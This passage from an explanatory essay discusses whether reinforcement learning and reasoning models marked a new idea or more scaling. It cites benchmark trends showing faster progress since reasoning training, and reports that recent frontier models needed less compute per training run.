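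Whether reinforcement learning counts as an essential new idea depends on the definition, and it's fairest to use definitions from before the result. Brown and colleagues had expected pure prediction to reach limits, so by their standard something more was needed, and they correctly guessed that it would include reinforcement learning. Reasoning models are more of the same by the standard of Amodei's list, which already included reinforcement learning. These models did not need Marcus's explicit rules and variables built into the network, although many now run ordinary computer programs as tools.

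Amodei's wider definition has some support, because reinforcement learning also improves with scale. Microsoft AI (2026) says it designed the training of MAI-Thinking-1 for steady gains over many thousands of steps, with performance rising in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training. Pretraining gives the same diminishing but dependable returns.

Progress also sped up with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist, who had predicted in 2020 that larger language models might disappoint, suspects that both companies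 got the same boost from large-scale reasoning training at different times. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help write its code. If nostalgebraist is right, the two clearest accelerations in the index came from a change in training method rather than simply from enlarging the base model.

The size of a single training run is now a weaker guide to a model's ability than it was in 2020. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that were the most capable of their time, had each taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far less. GPT-3's total was about 320 times smaller than that limit. Kaplan says that most recent gains have come from better algorithms, and thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations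 in a single run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning.
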